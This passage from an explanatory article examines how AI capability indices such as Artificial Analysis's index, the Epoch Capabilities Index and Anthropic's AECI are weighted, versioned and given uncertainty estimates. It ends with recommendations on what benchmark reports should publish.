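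The weights still determine the target mix, and some of their effects are hard to see in the table. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science both test command-line work and together make up 25% of the index, but they belong to different categories. An item's weight also depends on how many items its benchmark has. CritPt's 40 physics problems make up 10% of the index, so each counts for a quarter of an index point. The accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, also makes up 10% but has 3,000 questions, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 75 of them.

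Small evaluations with large weights make the index noisy. For a model that scores about 50% on FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench evaluations, the choice of items in those four alone gives the index a standard error of up to 1.5 points. The gap between two similar models has about the same standard error if their results correlate at 0.5, so a lead of a point or two may disappear on other tasks of the same kind.

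AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, brings a different kind of score into the average. AI judges compare pairs of submissions and grade others against checklists, and the company turns the results into an Elo rating. It then converts the rating into a score between 0 and 1 with

$$\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000},$$

cutting off anything outside that range. At a weight of 15%, 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 index points. Had the company chosen a range of 1,000 instead of 2,000, they would be worth 1.5, so the conversion affects the evaluation's influence as much as the stated weight does. Epoch AI avoids the question by leaving out benchmarks that report Elo ratings.

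A model's Elo rating depends on which models it is compared with, so it changes as new ones are added. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating used in its index when it adds a model. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that the rating on the company's website can keep changing, so a model's current category scores may no longer average to its official total.

#### Changes of version

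A fixed average becomes less useful as models solve its evaluations, so the company keeps replacing them. When it introduced version 4.0, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to the technology site VentureBeat, even though the models had not become worse.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released three more updates between June and September. Version 4.1 upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights. Version 4.1.1 mainly brought better grading models, which Artificial Analysis reported raised scores slightly but left the ranking largely unchanged, with Claude Opus 5 first at 63. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private test sets, which developers can't tune their models to.

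A reader who compares the score of 50 on version 4.0 with the 63 on version 4.1.1 therefore can't tell how much of the rise is progress. Raschka gives the same warning about totals from different versions. Tracking progress over time would require running old and new models on the same version.

Epoch AI's index handles time better because a new benchmark joins the existing scale instead of restarting it. However, each refit shifts the scores slightly, and they no longer have a unit that readers can easily interpret.

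Converting scores into a familiar unit helps somewhat. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their paper's capability units to time horizons. It puts GPT-5 at about 3 hours, between the estimates METR made before and after enlarging its task suite.

| | Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.1 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
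|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 9 | 41 |
| Source of scores | The company's own runs | Epoch AI's runs, independent leaderboards and developers |
| Weight of each benchmark | Set by the company | Estimated from its slope and noise |
| Missing scores | Avoided by testing every model | Allowed, with a minimum of four benchmarks |
| When an old model's score changes | With a new version | With every refit, usually slightly |
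| Best suited to | Comparing current models | Following progress over several years |

### Anthropic's version of the Epoch index

Anthropic maintains its own fork of the Epoch index, the AECI, and uses it to check whether AI progress is accelerating. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that the two indices are not directly comparable, although the published AECI values appear to be on Epoch AI's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on both, and Anthropic's newest models score just above 160.

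The reason it gives is that only a few models and evaluations connect Anthropic's internal results to the public ones.

Suppose the two halves of the data are connected by four shared scores, each with an error of 5 points in capability. The offset between the halves then has an error of about $5/\sqrt{4} = 2.5$ points. This error shifts every model that depends on the internal benchmarks by the same amount, so it cancels in a comparison between two Claude models but remains in full in a comparison between a Claude model and a competitor's. Only more shared scores can reduce it, so adding internal benchmarks doesn't help.

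Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in the method, since another reasonable selection could have emphasized or hidden Claude Mythos Preview's strengths. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for that model, so few helped estimate its score precisely.

A smaller problem is that the values shift with each refit. Anthropic notes this about its own values in the system card for Claude Opus 5, and Epoch AI's also shift. The shifts are well within the error bars, but the differences between the models are too.

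| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

The last row is from a later system card, in which Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be at a similar level to Claude Mythos 5.

The AECI intervals in the Opus 5 report are probably too narrow. Anthropic computed them by refitting the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results are similar. For a simple average, the spread between such subsets is only half the standard error. The AECI isn't a simple average, but unless Anthropic corrected for the overlap, the correct intervals could be nearly twice as wide.

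Anthropic mainly uses the index to compare slopes. It fits one line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose. It tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models and by refitting the scale at each past release date, and still found an upward bend. It attributed the bend to human research advances rather than to AI doing the research.

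A ratio of slopes depends on the scale having true intervals, which Lewis disputes. An acceleration can also easily appear by chance. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar two-line method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Choosing a method

Each of the four methods removes some of the effect of difficulty and leaves a different error behind.

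| Method | Data it needs | What it controls | What it distorts or loses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Both models' results on the same items | The difficulty main effect, with no assumed curve | Applies to one mix of items and has no result for models tested elsewhere | Which of these two models does better on these items? |
| Shared ability scale | Many results, connected by shared models or items | Differences in difficulty between tests | Assumes one main ability, has no natural unit, is imprecise near 0% and 100%, and can shift with each refit | How do models that took different tests compare? |
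| Reference performer | The reference's results or prices for the same items | Difficulty, as far as it is the same for the reference and the models | Over- or under-corrects where the two find different items hard, and depends on how the reference worked | Does the model match the staff, the market or chance? |
| Stratified reporting | A difficulty level for every item, with many items in each level | The mix of easy and hard items | Has wide error bars in each level, more false positives, and any errors in the labels | On which kind of work is the model better? |

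A composite index has the weaknesses of whichever method it uses. The Artificial Analysis index works like a paired comparison with chosen weights, and it provides little information about models or tasks outside the suite. The Epoch index can compare models with few scores in common, but it relies on its curve to do so.

### What a report should publish

Readers often need a different method from the one the evaluator chose. Five things let them switch.

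1. Item-level results, with one row for each model, item and run, and the version of the model and the scaffold. These allow paired tests, refitted scales and new weights. An evaluator with a private test set can publish passes and fails under coded item numbers without revealing the questions.
2. The source of the difficulty estimates. If they come from models, the evaluator should list the models, give the date, and state whether any of them are also in the comparison. If they come from people, readers need to know how many there were and how they worked.
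3. The mix of items, meaning the number at each difficulty level and the target mix. For an index, this includes the weight of every benchmark, any formula that converts scores, and the version number. It should also show which scores came from developers.
4. Unadjusted scores next to the adjusted ones. A reader who sees only the adjusted number can't tell whether a change came from the model or from the adjustment, as happened when the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench fell without any new forecasts.
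5. Uncertainty for the gaps between models as well as for each score, with a note on whether the evaluator resampled runs, items or whole benchmarks. The resulting error bars can differ several-fold for the same pair of models.
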